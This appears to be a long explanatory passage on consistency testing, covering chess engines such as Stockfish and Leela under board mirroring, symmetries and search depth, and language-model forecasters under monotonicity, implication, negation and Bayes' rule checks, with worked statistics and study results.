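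Leela also examined Re8 less thoroughly before the move was played, because it spread its 400 nodes over several possible moves. Afterwards, it could use all 400 on the resulting position. The check therefore compares a partial search of a move with a fuller one, which helps explain why it finds many more differences than mirroring does.

Differences above 0.5 occurred after 0.03% of recommended moves, or about 120 times in the sample. If an engine with these settings made 30 middle-game moves per game and failed at the same rate, such a difference would occur about once every 110 games. Not all of them would be blunders like Re8, since the evaluation can also jump in the mover's favour. Because no move can improve the mover's correct evaluation, such a jump would mean that the engine had underrated a good move.

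### The same checks on Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues repeated all four checks on Stockfish 15.1, an update of the release that Méndez and colleagues had tested. They used two versions of it, one that scored positions with a small neural network called NNUE and one that used a "classical" formula written by human experts. To make each version about as strong as Leela at 400 nodes, they ran matches of at least 1,000 games against Leela and adjusted Stockfish's node count until each side scored about half the points. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes and the classical version about 4.1 million. Because the classical version took so long, they tested it on only 200,000 positions per check.

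They converted Stockfish's centipawns into probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and then into Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

| Check on Stockfish 15.1 | Neural: above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Classical: above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 25.6% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 17.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Mirroring | 25.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 16.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
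| Forced move | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Board symmetries | 7.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

For recommended moves, differences above 0.5 were almost 40 times as common in the neural version of Stockfish as in Leela. The two engines use the ends of the scale differently, so this ratio does not measure their relative consistency. Leela gives 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced mate, while Stockfish's conversion gives a 100% chance of winning once a win is likely enough. A disagreement about whether an attack succeeds might therefore appear as 0.2 against 0.8 in Leela and as 0 against 1 in Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues conclude that the conversion inflates Stockfish's differences, but they also take the large differences as evidence that its winning probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often the engine would win.

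Comparing checks within one engine is safer than comparing engines. Mirroring is by far the easiest check for Leela but among the hardest for both versions of Stockfish. Stretching the evaluation scale would affect all four checks, so it cannot easily explain why mirroring ranks so differently. Martin and colleagues trace most of the differences between Stockfish's evaluations of mirrored positions in shallow searches to the order in which the engine considers moves.

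In the neural version of Stockfish, the board symmetries produced the fewest differences above 0.05 but the most above 0.5. Nearly a quarter of their differences above 0.05 were also above 0.5, compared with about 4% for recommended moves. One possible reason is that positions with so few pieces are often clearly won or clearly drawn. Stockfish would then give the same score to every version of most positions, and when the scores did differ, one would indicate a draw and the other a win.

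The classical version usually had fewer large differences than the neural one, even though its formula scores positions less accurately. But it also examined about 50 times as many nodes, so the table does not show that the formula itself is more consistent.

### Language models as chess evaluators

More recent tests have examined language models, which can evaluate a position without calculating moves in the way an engine does. Hu and colleagues tested six models available in late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models received each position as text and had to give a score in centipawns.

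For one test, the researchers removed all pawns from positions reached by random moves and paired each resulting position with the same position rotated by 180 degrees. They counted a pair as consistent if its two scores were within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a bishop. Even so, the best model was consistent on only 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

That figure combines two kinds of failure. Sometimes a model gave two very different scores, and sometimes it gave none, often because it wrongly called the rotated position illegal. An average over only the pairs with two ordinary scores would have covered between 32 and 366 of the 500 pairs, depending on the model. It would have hidden most of the failures and made the ranking of the models misleading. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the share of consistent pairs alongside the average difference.

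When Hu and colleagues gave the models positions that really were illegal, the models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of them. Since some models accepted many illegal positions, simple caution about strange boards may not explain the false claims of illegality.

Not all the rotated pairs were equivalent. In 223 of them, at least one player could castle in the original position but not in the rotated one, because rotation put the king and rook on the wrong squares. If only White loses the right to castle, White's correct evaluation cannot rise, so a monotonicity check would still be sound. If both players lose it, the correct evaluation could move in either direction. Hu and colleagues kept a pair only if Stockfish 16.1, searching 10 half-moves ahead, scored the two positions within 80 centipawns of each other. This makes it unlikely that castling explains many of the differences above 300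 centipawns.

The filter also guarantees that Stockfish passes this test, so the results can't be used to measure how much more consistent it is than the language models. A tester couldn't use such a filter on the strongest engine, because a more reliable engine is needed to confirm that two positions are equivalent. The exact symmetries that Fluri and colleagues used require only the rules of chess.

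The models were more consistent under the other changes, which included reflecting the position left to right, swapping the colours and describing the position in ordinary words. GPT-5.1 had the smallest average inconsistency across these tests, about 186 centipawns. Differences of more than 300 centipawns were still common for every model.

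## Whether the chess inconsistencies are faults

If an engine gives a position and its mirror image different evaluations, at least one of them is wrong. But programmers usually use "fault" only for a coding mistake that should be corrected. Martin and colleagues reran the Stockfish tests of Méndez and colleagues and concluded that the differences are a feature of how engines search, not a bug. Fluri and colleagues regard such differences as evidence that even superhuman engines make incorrect decisions. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the differences disappear when an engine calculates longer.

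### Depth, positions and version

Méndez and colleagues had Stockfish look 10 half-moves ahead, or five moves by each player. Martin and colleagues asked four titled players, two of them grandmasters, about this depth, and all four said it was too shallow for any purpose. One said preparing openings required at least 30 half-moves. The researchers therefore expected violations to become rarer in deeper searches.

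The researchers reran the test at depth 10 and got failure rates close to the original ones. Repeating the rerun gave identical results because Stockfish is deterministic on a single processor thread, so random noise cannot explain the violations.

They then raised the depth to 15 and 20 on the same positions, and their prediction failed. Violations under mirroring rose by 6.9 percentage points on average across the limits they tried. Violations after the engine's recommended move rose by 5.9 points, and those under left-to-right reflection fell by only 1.9 points.

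The results depended heavily on the choice of positions. The original collection mixed random positions, endings and checkmate problems with about 600 positions from real games. When the researchers kept only the positions from real games, the share of mirrored pairs that broke the loosest limits at depth 10 fell from about 10% to about 1%. On these positions, searching to depth 20 did lower the average violation rate for mirroring, by 7.7 points.

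They also took 21,000 positions from games played by amateurs through top grandmasters on Lichess, a free chess site. At depth 20, left-to-right reflection produced violations in 3.4% of cases on average, and in almost none once the limit exceeded 30 centipawns. Changing the engine mattered less, and Stockfish 15 and 16 gave similar results on realistic positions.

Results for a single position can vary erratically with search depth, which the averages don't show. Stockfish 15 scored the position from a Carlsen game at +66 and its mirror image at −217. The researchers compared the two evaluations at each depth up to 30, with limits of 25 centipawns and a ratio of 0.25. The evaluations agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, disagreed at 20, 22 and 24, and agreed again from 25 to 30. A tester who stopped at depth 19 would have missed the large violation one half-move deeper.

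The researchers let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, with no depth limit. In each case they found a depth beyond which the violations stopped, and they concluded that such a depth always exists. The sample supports only a weaker claim, because even if 1.5% of realistic positions were exceptions, a random sample of 200 would contain none about 5% of the time. A 15-minute search also cannot show what happens at depths it does not reach, and the evaluations for the Carlsen position agreed at eight successive depths before they diverged. The depth at which violations stop also varies between positions, so a tester cannot choose one safe depth in advance.

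### How a mirrored board changes the search

Stockfish lists the legal moves in a position before examining them, and the initial order is arbitrary. It stores the locations of the pieces as strings of bits and scans them in a fixed direction, so a pawn on c3 might come before a pawn on f3. Reflecting the board left to right swaps the two pawns' squares, and the pawn whose moves were listed first now comes second.

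The order matters because Stockfish does not examine every line equally. Suppose White can play A or B, and the engine examines A first, valuing it at 50 centipawns for White. It then finds a reply to B that holds White to 20. It can abandon B at once, because Black's other replies could only lower B's value further. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning.

Exact alpha-beta pruning, which is central to Martin and colleagues' explanation, only saves time. If B came first in the example, the engine would do more work and still arrive at 50. The evaluation can change because Stockfish also takes shortcuts that might be wrong. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) names two of them, forward pruning and reduction. Forward pruning drops moves that look bad without proving that they are, and reduction searches less promising moves, often those late in the list, less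 deeply. If a sacrifice that forces mate comes third in the list, Stockfish may search it fully and find the mate. If the same sacrifice comes twentieth on the mirrored board, the engine may stop before reaching the mate and register only that White has lost a piece.

Stockfish repeats the search at increasing depths and uses the results of each round to decide which moves to examine first in the next. An unlucky order early on can therefore affect later rounds, but deeper searches also correct many of the early estimates, so the evaluations of the two boards tend to converge.

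Engine programmers knew about the effect long before these studies. In the TalkChess thread *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*, the user tissatussa asked why Stockfish 7 scored a position differently after the colours were exchanged. One reply explained, as above, that flipping the board changes the order of the moves and therefore which moves the engine reduces. Another member ran Stockfish 8 on both boards without any search, and it scored them at exactly 0.70 pawns for White and 0.70 for Black, so the difference had to come from the search. But those versions used a handwritten formula, so the result does not prove that the neural network in later versions is equally symmetrical.

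### What happened when the moves came in the same order

Martin and colleagues tested the explanation by editing the part of Stockfish that generates moves. Their version sorted the legal moves by the program's numerical code for each, but on the transformed board it first translated each move back to the original board. If c3–c4 came first on one board, f3–f4 would come first on its left-to-right reflection. They counted a difference as explained if the ordinary engine gave the two boards different evaluations and the edited engine gave them identical ones.

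The results for mirroring were as follows, with differences apparently in pawns. The Lichess positions exclude any in which a player could still castle.

| Positions | Depth | Median difference | Mean difference | Differences explained by move order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 0.10 | 3.23 | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 0 | 3.66 | 10.0% |
| Lichess | 10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 64.5% |
| Lichess | 20 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.9% |

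At depth 10, the order of moves explains nearly all the differences on random positions and about two-thirds of those on Lichess positions. At depth 20 it fully explains few of them, but the share rises to about half for both sets if differences that shrank to less than 0.4 are also counted.

The low figures at depth 20 imply that move generation is not the whole cause. Stockfish is deterministic, so if the two boards differed only in the order of the generated moves, sorting would have removed every difference at every depth. Another possible cause is the table where the engine stores positions it has already examined. A position and its mirror image get unrelated storage keys, so in a long search the engine may overwrite different entries on the two boards.

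The table also shows the median falling with depth while the mean rises. Deeper searches bring the evaluations in most pairs closer together but leave a few very far apart. At depth 20, more than 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions differed from their mirror images by 100 or more. In every such case, Stockfish had found a forced mate on one board and missed it on the other. This may be why greater depth increased the violations in the original collection, which contained many random positions and checkmate problems.

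Sorting the moves reduced these extreme differences to less than 0.4 in about 45% of the random cases and 60% of the Lichess cases. That left about 2% of random positions and 0.2% of Lichess positions unexplained. The researchers looked at a sample by hand and found that these tended to have very high scores. Missing a mate in such a position may do no harm if the engine wins anyway, but the missed mate could also be the only way to win.

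### How much more search helps

Fluri and colleagues measured search effort in nodes, the number of positions examined, instead of half-moves. They ran the recommended-move check on Leela Chess Zero with budgets from 1 to 3,200 nodes. A budget of 1 node amounts to the neural network's judgment without any search.

| Nodes | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
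| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first hundred nodes remove most of the large differences. After that, progress is slower. Going from 400 nodes to 3,200, eight times as many, cut the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the threshold. The researchers found that, once the engine searches at all, the logarithm of the number of failures falls almost in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of nodes rises. The failure rate $F$ then depends on the number of nodes $N$ roughly as

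$$F(N) \propto N^{-a}, \qquad a = \frac{\log(\text{reduction in failures})}{\log(\text{increase in nodes})}.$$

Searching eight times as many nodes cut the number of failures above 0.05 threefold, which gives $a \approx 0.53$, and the number above 0.25 by a factor of 6.6, which gives $a \approx 0.91$. If the trend continued, cutting the failures to a tenth would take nearly 80 times as many nodes for differences above 0.05 and about 13 times as many for those above 0.25. Even correct estimates can drift slightly after a recommended move, and no amount of search would remove that drift.

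These results conflict less with the Stockfish replication than they may seem to, because each extra half-move of depth multiplies the number of nodes. Even if each half-move multiplied that number by only 1.5, a search to depth 20 would take about 58 times as many nodes as a search to depth 10. Violations can therefore become rare at the depths strong players use even if they fall slowly with each extra node.

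Fluri and colleagues also repeated the checks on Stockfish with its classical formula, using 81,000 nodes instead of 4.1 million, which gave it the same budget as the neural version. The share of positions with differences above 0.05 rose from 16.4% to 25.8% for mirroring and from 3.7% to 25.9% for board symmetries. The share with differences above 0.5 rose proportionally more, from 0.2% to 1.0% for mirroring and from 0.4% to 6.9% for board symmetries.

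They took this as slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than the quality of the formula or network that scores each position. With 81,000 nodes each, the classical and neural versions had similar rates of differences above 0.05 for mirroring and recommended moves. But the classical version had more such differences after forced moves (25.0% against 11.1%) and under board symmetries (25.9% against 7.5%), so the scoring method matters too. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 16 removed the classical formula in June 2023, so this experiment is useful evidence about search but not about current versions of the engine.

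### A wrong evaluation that may not be worth fixing

One argument for calling the differences a feature is that Stockfish has to find good moves in limited time, and it does so by guessing which lines it can neglect. Martin and colleagues point out that at shallow depths the engine has no information that would justify one order of moves over another. A patch could force the same order on mirrored boards, but it would take time from the search, and they expect no meaningful gain in performance. Mathieu Acher, who co-wrote the replication, adds in a post about it, *Metamorphic Testing, Reproducibility, and a Curious Chess Engine Mystery*, that the patch would make the code more complex.

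Still, the two scores for the Carlsen position can't both be right. They differ by 150 centipawns, so at least one is off by 75 or more. Martin and colleagues explain how Stockfish's search arrives at a wrong score, which is compatible with Fluri and colleagues' claim that the score is wrong. Acher writes that many of the differences at depth 10 are debatable but that this one, at depth 20, stands out.

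The proposed patch would not necessarily correct the error either. If Stockfish examined corresponding moves in the same order on both boards, it might score the Carlsen position at 66 both times or at 217 both times. The violation would disappear, but the engine could still be as wrong as before on at least one board. The unpatched engine has an advantage for someone analysing a game, because a disagreement between mirrored boards is a sign that they should search deeper before trusting the score.

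Some violations do come from ordinary programming mistakes. In the thread that tissatussa started, a programmer described running the evaluation function of Komodo, another engine, on a board and its flipped copy. The test exposed an error in the code for attacks by queens and rooks lined up behind a pawn. On one board the code found the rook first and missed the queen's attack, while on the other it found the queen first and counted the attack. The test involved no search, so an unlucky order of moves could not have caused the inconsistency. The programmer fixed the error but said that such repairs rarely add much to an engine's rating.

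Whether a wrong score matters also depends on who uses it. If an engine's scores for all the available moves are too high by the same amount, it will still choose the same move, so the error doesn't affect its play. But a player preparing an opening relies on the score itself. One player whom Martin and colleagues interviewed considered an advantage of 30 centipawns significant in the quiet Italian Game. Another would accept losses of 500 centipawns in chaotic positions if a human opponent was unlikely to find the right moves. With a single limit for all positions, a test will therefore flag some differences that don't matter to players and miss others that could mislead a grandmaster.

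Sometimes the recommended move also changes. In *why is the engine move in the italian game vs two knights*, a thread on Lichess, a player reports that the engine recommended a knight attack in one opening position and a pawn move in its colour-reversed counterpart. The site had marked the knight attack as an inaccuracy in one of the player's games. This is one anecdote, and both moves may be good, but the player received contradictory advice about equivalent positions.

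### Evidence from actual play

To show that the inconsistencies are harmless, Martin and colleagues would need to compare the strength of the patched and unpatched engines. They report no games between the two, so their claim that the patch would bring no meaningful gain is a prediction, though a plausible one. Stockfish's developers already have a procedure for such comparisons. According to their guide *Creating my first test*, contributors who want to try a new neural network should run a sequential probability ratio test at both short and long time controls.

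This kind of test keeps playing games until the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses, for example that a change makes the engine stronger by a stated amount or that it makes no difference. After each game, the tester calculates

$$L = \frac{\Pr(\text{results so far} \mid \text{stronger})}{\Pr(\text{results so far} \mid \text{no difference})}.$$

If the tester accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, the test stops when $L$ rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. A patch that slowed Stockfish down would also have to make up for the playing strength lost to the slowdown.

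A match is a good test of whether the patch deserves a place in Stockfish but a poor way to rule out rare blunders. Suppose a repair turned one loss into a win in every 1,000 games, so that the engine's average score per game rose by 0.001. If half the games were draws, the variance of one result would be about 0.125, and the gain would equal two standard errors only after

$$\frac{4 \times 0.125}{0.001^2} = 500{,}000$$

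games. A shorter match could easily end without detecting the improvement.

Fluri and colleagues would need to show that violations lead to bad moves often enough to matter. Their best example is Re8, a blunder that Leela recommended although it allowed a forced mate. One example is not enough to establish how many of the other large differences involve bad moves. Violation rates alone are also a poor guide to strength. Fluri and colleagues note that, with 81,000 nodes each, the neural version of Stockfish would win a large majority of games against the classical one. Yet the two had almost the same rate of differences above 0.05 under mirroring.

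Endings with few pieces can help connect the two, because databases of perfect play give the correct result. Sadmine and colleagues used these databases to test Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29, the same versions that Fluri and colleagues tested. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. With up to 400 nodes of search, both engines made far fewer mistakes in the four sets of positions they were retested on.

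A tester could apply the same method to pairs of mirrored endings and compare how often the engine makes mistakes when its evaluations agree and when they differ. The tester would have to compare endings of similar difficulty, since difficulty alone might cause both a violation and a bad move. For positions with more pieces, the tester could start matches between the patched and unpatched engines from positions that the unpatched engine had evaluated inconsistently. That would take far fewer games than waiting for such positions to arise in normal play.

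## Forecasting: questions whose answers must rise, fall or nest

Directional rules are easier to find in forecasting than in chess, because time runs one way and many events cannot happen without others.

### Quantities, deadlines and implications

Some quantities can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre world record can only fall, and the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can only rise. If a tester asks a model for the sprint record in several future years, the answer for a later year should never be slower than the answer for an earlier one.

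A tester can also keep the event fixed and move the deadline. A landing on Mars before 2030 is also a landing before 2035, so the later deadline needs at least as high a probability. More generally, if event A cannot happen without event B, then B must be at least as likely as A. For example, a team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, and a season with at least ten hurricanes also has at least five.

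Quantities need a little more care, because the answers are numbers instead of probabilities. Let $X_s$ be the 100-metre record in some year $s$ and $X_t$ the record in a later year $t$. Any time $x$ that the record has reached by year $s$, it has also reached by year $t$, so

$$\Pr(X_t \le x) \ge \Pr(X_s \le x).$$

The median forecast is the time that the record has an even chance of reaching or beating. Because the record can only fall, the median for the later year cannot be higher, and neither can the average, but the most likely value can. Suppose the record in 2030 has a 40% chance of being 9.50 seconds and a 20% chance each of being 9.56, 9.57 and 9.58. If any record above 9.55 is sure to fall to exactly 9.55 by 2035, the most likely value rises from 9.50 to 9.55. The example is contrived, but a question about what the record "will be" could be answered with any of these three measures,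 so asking for the median is clearer.

A record time can also rise. Ben Johnson ran 9.83 seconds in 1987, but athletics officials annulled the time after he admitted to doping, and the record went back up to the 9.92 that Carl Lewis ran in 1988. Annulments are too rare to have much effect on a median forecast, but they mean that the rule does not always hold. A tester can fix this by asking for the lowest time that officials will have recognised as a record by the end of the year, even if they later annul it.

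One example question from Fluri and colleagues is how many new medicines the FDA, the American drug regulator, will approve "by the year X". A total counted from a fixed starting date cannot fall. But a model might interpret the question as meaning approvals during that year alone, which can fall from one year to the next.

Deadlines cause similar trouble. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The question's title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its detailed conditions accept a landing on or before 31 December 2030. Suppose a tester pairs this with a question about a landing before July 2030. The July deadline is later than the one in the title but earlier than the one in the conditions. The July question therefore needs at least as high a probability as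 the Metaculus question if the tester goes by the title, but no higher if the tester goes by the conditions.

### The 2023 test

Fluri and colleagues prepared 50 questions about sports records, the number of people who accomplish some feat, and running totals such as drug approvals. They wrote some by hand and some with GPT-4's help. For each question, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the value in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The prompt included one worked example, and the models reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers took the median of repeated runs for each year.

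They scored each series with Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the years and ignores how far apart the forecasts are. It is 1 if the forecasts run in the right order and −1 if they run in exactly the wrong one. The violation score is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2},$$

which runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers called a violation "strong" if the score was above 0.2. With the randomness setting at zero, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%.

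Both models are long out of date, and 50 questions give only a rough estimate even for them. GPT-4's 16% is 8 of the 50 questions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 28%.

On the same models, the researchers also ran the negation and rewording checks and one based on Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A),$$

which holds because both sides equal the chance that $A$ and $B$ both happen.

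| Check | Questions or sets | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong violations | Mean score | GPT-4: strong violations | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 0.34 | 10.9% | 0.10 |
| Rewording | 104 | 30.8% | 0.21 | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 0.23 | 16.0% | 0.11 |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 0.28 | 58.8% | 0.25 |

The checks use different scales, so the table does not show which rule the models broke most badly. For negation and rewording, a score of 0.2 means that two probabilities that should agree are 20 percentage points apart. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.04 gives 0.2. A model that put the chance of both events at 12% when calculated one way and 7% when calculated the other would already have a strong violation. For monotonicity, a score of 0.2 measures how badly the order is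 mixed up and cannot be converted to percentage points.

Comparing the two models on the same check is safer. GPT-4 had about 80% fewer strong violations than GPT-3.5-turbo on negation and about 60% fewer on rewording and monotonicity, but only 14% fewer on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks may still expose errors after models learn to pass the simple ones.

### Working out the score by hand

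With five forecasts, the rank correlation is easy to calculate. Number the forecasts from 1 to 5 in the order in which they should come, and let $d$ be the difference between a forecast's actual rank and the rank it should have. If no two forecasts are equal,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{5(5^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{20},$$

and the violation score is $\sum d^2/40$.

If the forecasts for two neighbouring years swap ranks, each is off by one. Then $\sum d^2 = 2$, the correlation is 0.9 and the score is 0.05, far below the threshold for a strong violation.

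| Ranks of the forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 | $\sum d^2$ | Correlation | Score | Strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | No |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.10 | No |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.20 | No |
| 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 40 | −1 | 1 | Yes |

The model in the fourth row forecasts that a quantity that can only rise will fall from 2025 to 2028 and again from 2028 to 2032, yet these forecasts do not count as a strong violation. GPT-4 therefore broke the rule at least once on at least 16% of questions, and possibly on many more.

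The score also does not reflect the size of a reversal. Suppose a model forecasts that 7,500 people will have climbed Everest by 2025, then 9,000, 14,000, 10,000 and 16,000 by the later dates. The total drops by 4,000 between 2032 and 2036, which is impossible, but the score is only 0.05. Now suppose a model forecasts a sprint record of 9.58 seconds for the first four dates and 9.59 for 2040. If equal forecasts get the average of their ranks, as is usual for ties, the score is 0.85, although the forecasts differ by only a hundredth of a second.

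Ties can give a positive score to a series that obeys the rule. If the record stays at 9.58 for the first four dates and falls to 9.55 in 2040, the correlation is about 0.71 and the score about 0.15. No series in the right order can score higher, so the limit of 0.2 does not create false alarms. The mean scores are less reliable, because they may include positive scores from series without violations. If a model gives 9.58 for all five dates, the correlation is undefined, and a tester has to record the series as a pass by hand.

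Noise matters most for quantities that barely change. If a model's forecasts had no trend and random variation alone decided the order of its five answers, 99 of the 120 possible orders would count as strong violations. GPT-4's 16% is about what one would expect from a model that ordered the forecasts correctly on four questions in five and randomly on the rest. Fluri and colleagues' main control, which repeated identical questions, applies only to rewording. A control for monotonicity would have to measure how often the order changes when the same series is run again.

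### Turning a reversal into a price

Paleka and Tramèr, who had worked on the 2023 study, returned to forecasting in 2024 with a larger team. This time they tested only probabilities, not quantities, using ten logical rules. In their implication check, a yes to question $P$ guarantees a yes to question $Q$, so the forecast for $P$ must be no higher than the forecast for $Q$.

They wanted one unit for all ten rules, and they chose the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A bettor facing fixed prices could raise the stakes without limit and make any profit at all, so they assumed a market whose prices move as someone trades. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ receives

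$$\ln p' - \ln p \quad \text{if the event happens,} \qquad \ln(1-p') - \ln(1-p) \quad \text{if it does not.}$$

The violation is the largest profit that the trader can be sure of whatever happens. If the forecast for $P$ is $a$ and the forecast for $Q$ is a lower number $b$, the trader does best by moving both prices to the same point between them, which guarantees a profit of

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{ab} + \sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right).$$

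The football forecasts give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. The trader moves both prices to about 0.449. It makes about 0.010 if Argentina wins the cup or goes out in the group stage, and about 0.213 if Argentina gets through the group and then loses. The violation is the guaranteed profit, about 0.010.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, so the football forecasts only just fail. They chose this limit because it corresponds to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the American presidency. Much smaller differences fail when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 4% for winning the cup and 1% for surviving the group stage also give a profit of about 0.010, although they are only 3 points apart. This seems right for rare events,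 since someone preparing for a disaster cares a great deal whether its probability is 1% or 4%.

The researchers took 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, and wrote others from news articles using language models. They then used GPT-4o to turn these into groups of logically related questions, and another model call to remove groups that lacked the intended structure. For each rule, most forecasters received 200 groups based on the website questions and 300 based on the news questions, with every question asked separately. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview.

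Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, and built 300 groups for each of the ten rules. They tested only GPT-4o on this set. The table gives the share of groups that reached the 0.01 limit for five of the rules.

| Rule | o1-mini, website questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, questions for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| Chance that two events both happen | 24% | 23% | 23% |
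| Rewording | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% | 66% |

The implication results changed little when the researchers repeated the analysis with a different measure, a statistical test. The test compares a reversal with the sampling error of a forecaster that estimates each probability from 400 simulated futures. By that test, o1-mini failed 29% of the implication checks on website questions and 19% on news questions.

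Both models did much better on implication than on negation or rewording, but this may be because the implication check is easier to pass. Negation and rewording require two numbers to agree, while implication only requires that $Q$ be at least as likely as $P$, which is easy to satisfy when $Q$ is much more likely. One side of the rule about two events is similarly easy to pass, because it only requires that the probability of both happening be no higher than the probability of either one.

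GPT-4o's 7% is lower than both figures for o1-mini, but the models answered different questions, and the questions for 2028 may have contained more pairs with an obvious gap. Still, in about 21 of the 300 pairs, GPT-4o gave a higher probability to an event than to something that must happen whenever that event does.

Accidentally training a model on the 2028 question set does not automatically spoil it as a benchmark, because nobody yet knows the answers. An ordinary benchmark loses its value if its answers get into a model's training data. A developer could still train a model to answer the published 2028 questions consistently, and Paleka and colleagues suggest that future versions keep some questions secret.

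The questions can also become easier to answer consistently as their dates approach. One asks whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years between October 2024 and January 2028. A single year of weaker growth would make the answer no. A model with access to that news could then assign probabilities close to 0 to both this growth and any event that requires it, and keep the two probabilities in the right order without much skill. Results from 2026 or 2027 are therefore not directly comparable with GPT-4o's from 2024.

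### Current forecasting systems

When Fluri and colleagues ran their tests, language models probably forecast worse than people. That has changed, although it is hard to say by how much. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting systems based on language models as competitive with expert human forecasters. But some of the researchers work at Bridgewater AIA Labs, which builds such systems, and their experiments compare automated methods with each other, not with people. The paper also cites a May 2025 Metaculus report titled "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". Either the gap closed quickly after that, or the claim holds only for the best systems and some kinds of question. An independent comparison of these systems with expert forecasters on the same questions would be stronger evidence.

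Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 test of predicted quantities in successive years on current systems, so no recent figure is comparable with GPT-4's 16%. Newer tests use probabilities instead, and their results depend heavily on whether the model answers related questions separately or together.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) wrote ten series of six questions with increasingly demanding thresholds, based on questions in ForecastBench, a public benchmark that regularly adds new ones. One series asked whether Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on any day in 2026, then below $140, and so on to $100. A close below $140 is also a close below $150, so a model's probabilities should never rise along the series. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, first with each question in a new conversation and then with the whole series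 in one conversation.

In separate conversations, Gemini gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass, a region in eastern Ukraine, at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. Gemma made the same mistake, with 70% and 80%. Qwen gave Nvidia a 30% chance of closing below $140 but a 60% chance of closing below $130. These are clear violations. By the measure that Paleka and colleagues use, Gemini's Donbass forecasts would guarantee a trader about 0.05, five times the limit.

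Filbry and colleagues also ran ten tests of negation and ten of rewording. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, nearly every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini's violation rate across all three rules fell to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only 1 of 30 scenarios. The researchers conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but do not carry the same set of beliefs from one conversation to another.

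Noise could account for many of the failures behind the high rate in separate conversations, though probably not for 20- or 30-point reversals like those above. The models ran with a fairly high randomness setting of 0.7, and any reversal counted as a failure, however small. A series of six questions contains 15 pairs that could come out in the wrong order, and some thresholds were close together, such as baseball attendance of 71, 71.5 and 72 million.

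The low rate in a single conversation is also less impressive than it looks, because the model could see its earlier answers and the thresholds came in order. It only had to avoid giving a number above the previous one. If the first answer was badly wrong, keeping the others consistent with it could make them wrong too. Asking related questions together is still sensible for anyone who has to act on several forecasts at once, but it is a weaker test of consistency.

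*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) presents Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark with a score for chains of outcomes in which one implies the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the chains automatically, and most of the models did extremely well. This is consistent with the weaker results from separate conversations, because each chain consists of possible outcomes of the same event. A model that sees those outcomes side by side can easily keep their probabilities in order, much as Gemma did when it answered a whole series in one conversation.

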